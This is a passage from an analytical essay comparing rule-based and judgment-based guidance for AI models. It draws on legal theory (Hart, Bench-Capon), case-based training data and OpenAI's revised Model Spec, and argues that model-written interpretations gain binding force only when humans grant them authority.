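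Researchers at the University of Washington, who now work with Caputo, have begun building a collection of cases. They took legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which facts, such as a user's age or location, would change the proper response. A language model then generated new cases by varying those facts, and members of the public judged possible answers. This method resembles Bench-Capon's advice to train on near misses, because changing one fact at a time shows which fact makes the difference. When Caputo described the project, nobody had yet used the cases to train a language model.

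Caputo admits that his proposal is incomplete. Language models tend to write typical examples, but a principle needs rulings on unusual ones. Someone must also decide which rulings bind later decisions and how much weight to give each when they conflict. Examples may not resolve disputes about values.

Someone or something must also judge which new cases a precedent covers. A model that has learned to protect the belief in Father Christmas must still determine whether the tooth fairy, or a parent's story about a dead pet, is relevantly similar. Hart saw this problem both in teaching by example and in teaching by rule. Deciding more cases narrows the gaps, provided that somebody keeps deciding new ones and can overrule old ones. A court has the authority to do this, but 1,000 survey participants have only given their opinions. If 60% would tell the child the truth, the developer must still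 choose between following the majority and letting parents decide.

### Judgment in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* called it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, helping people choose and act for themselves, and showing care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to use good judgment in situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address".

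In their rewriting, He and colleagues tried to remove discretion by finding wording that would give the same result under every reading, which is close to what Hart called formalism. OpenAI does the opposite by leaving more for the model to decide when a case arises, and it has retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The Model Spec's "chain of command" explains which instruction prevails in a conflict, and a new section covers how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want. These provisions can settle whose instruction counts, but a model may still have to decide what "harm" means in that instruction.

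The examples in the Spec could help with that, much like precedents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks many of the new ones don't, because their answers are overdetermined. If the request in an example is illegal, dangerous and dishonest, a model can learn to refuse it but not which of the three would have been enough. Bench-Capon's first training set had the same defect, since most of the ineligible pensioners failed several conditions. Mowshowitz otherwise regards the new Spec as much like the old one, which he considered solid, so the Spec's organisation may have changed more than the way models behave.

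Whether broad values are better than narrow rules depends partly on whether anyone reviews and corrects bad decisions. Legal systems can use broad standards, He and colleagues argue, because courts publish their reasons and higher courts correct their mistakes. A language model may interpret "care" in millions of conversations without anyone reviewing the results. A company that relies more on its models' judgment therefore has more reason to sample their hard decisions, publish some of them and say which were wrong.

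### What better models can repair

Capable models already handle several problems that earlier classifiers could not. A model that reads the park rule can recognise a pram without a special label and infer that the council did not mean to ban it. It can read a Portuguese title about breast cancer and apply the written exception. Given the veterans' letter to the council, it can work out that the truck is a memorial. Better models will probably also be less sensitive to wording.

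Language models still need the letter of the law. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) point out that training on legal texts does not help a model determine whether a person was in a certain place at a certain time. Judges have to reach a decision even when the evidence is thin, so rules on the burden of proof determine who loses if a fact remains unproved. A system that simply picks the more likely story does not apply these rules.

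This gap can shrink as models gain tools. A model could call the dispatcher to ask whether the ambulance at the gate is responding to an emergency, or search a second database for the note about the school in Minab. However well it reads the rule, it would still need permission to make the call or run the search, and someone would need to have recorded the fact.

Disputes about authority are different. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where information is missing, and equivocality, where people interpret the same information in conflicting ways. More data can reduce uncertainty, but people have to resolve equivocality by negotiating what the situation means. Li concludes that AI cannot reliably do tasks that require this negotiation, however good the models become.

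That conclusion seems too strong as a claim about ability. Suppose the Iowa district gives an excellent model the whole novel, the statute and every court decision about it, so that no fact is missing. The model might write a better opinion than most lawyers on whether a scene that stops at the bedroom door "depicts" a sex act. It might also correctly predict how the state's highest court would rule, which would help a librarian who wants to avoid a lawsuit.

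But the opinion would not bind anyone until a person or body with the power to interpret the law adopted it. If a second excellent model wrote an equally good opinion for the other side, making both models more intelligent would not necessarily make them agree, just as greater intelligence would not necessarily make the American and Red Cross lawyers agree about the oil tanker. The state could settle the matter for librarians by passing a law that made one model's answer final. But the answer would be final because legislators had given the model authority, and they could have given the same authority to a much worse model or to a committee of parents.
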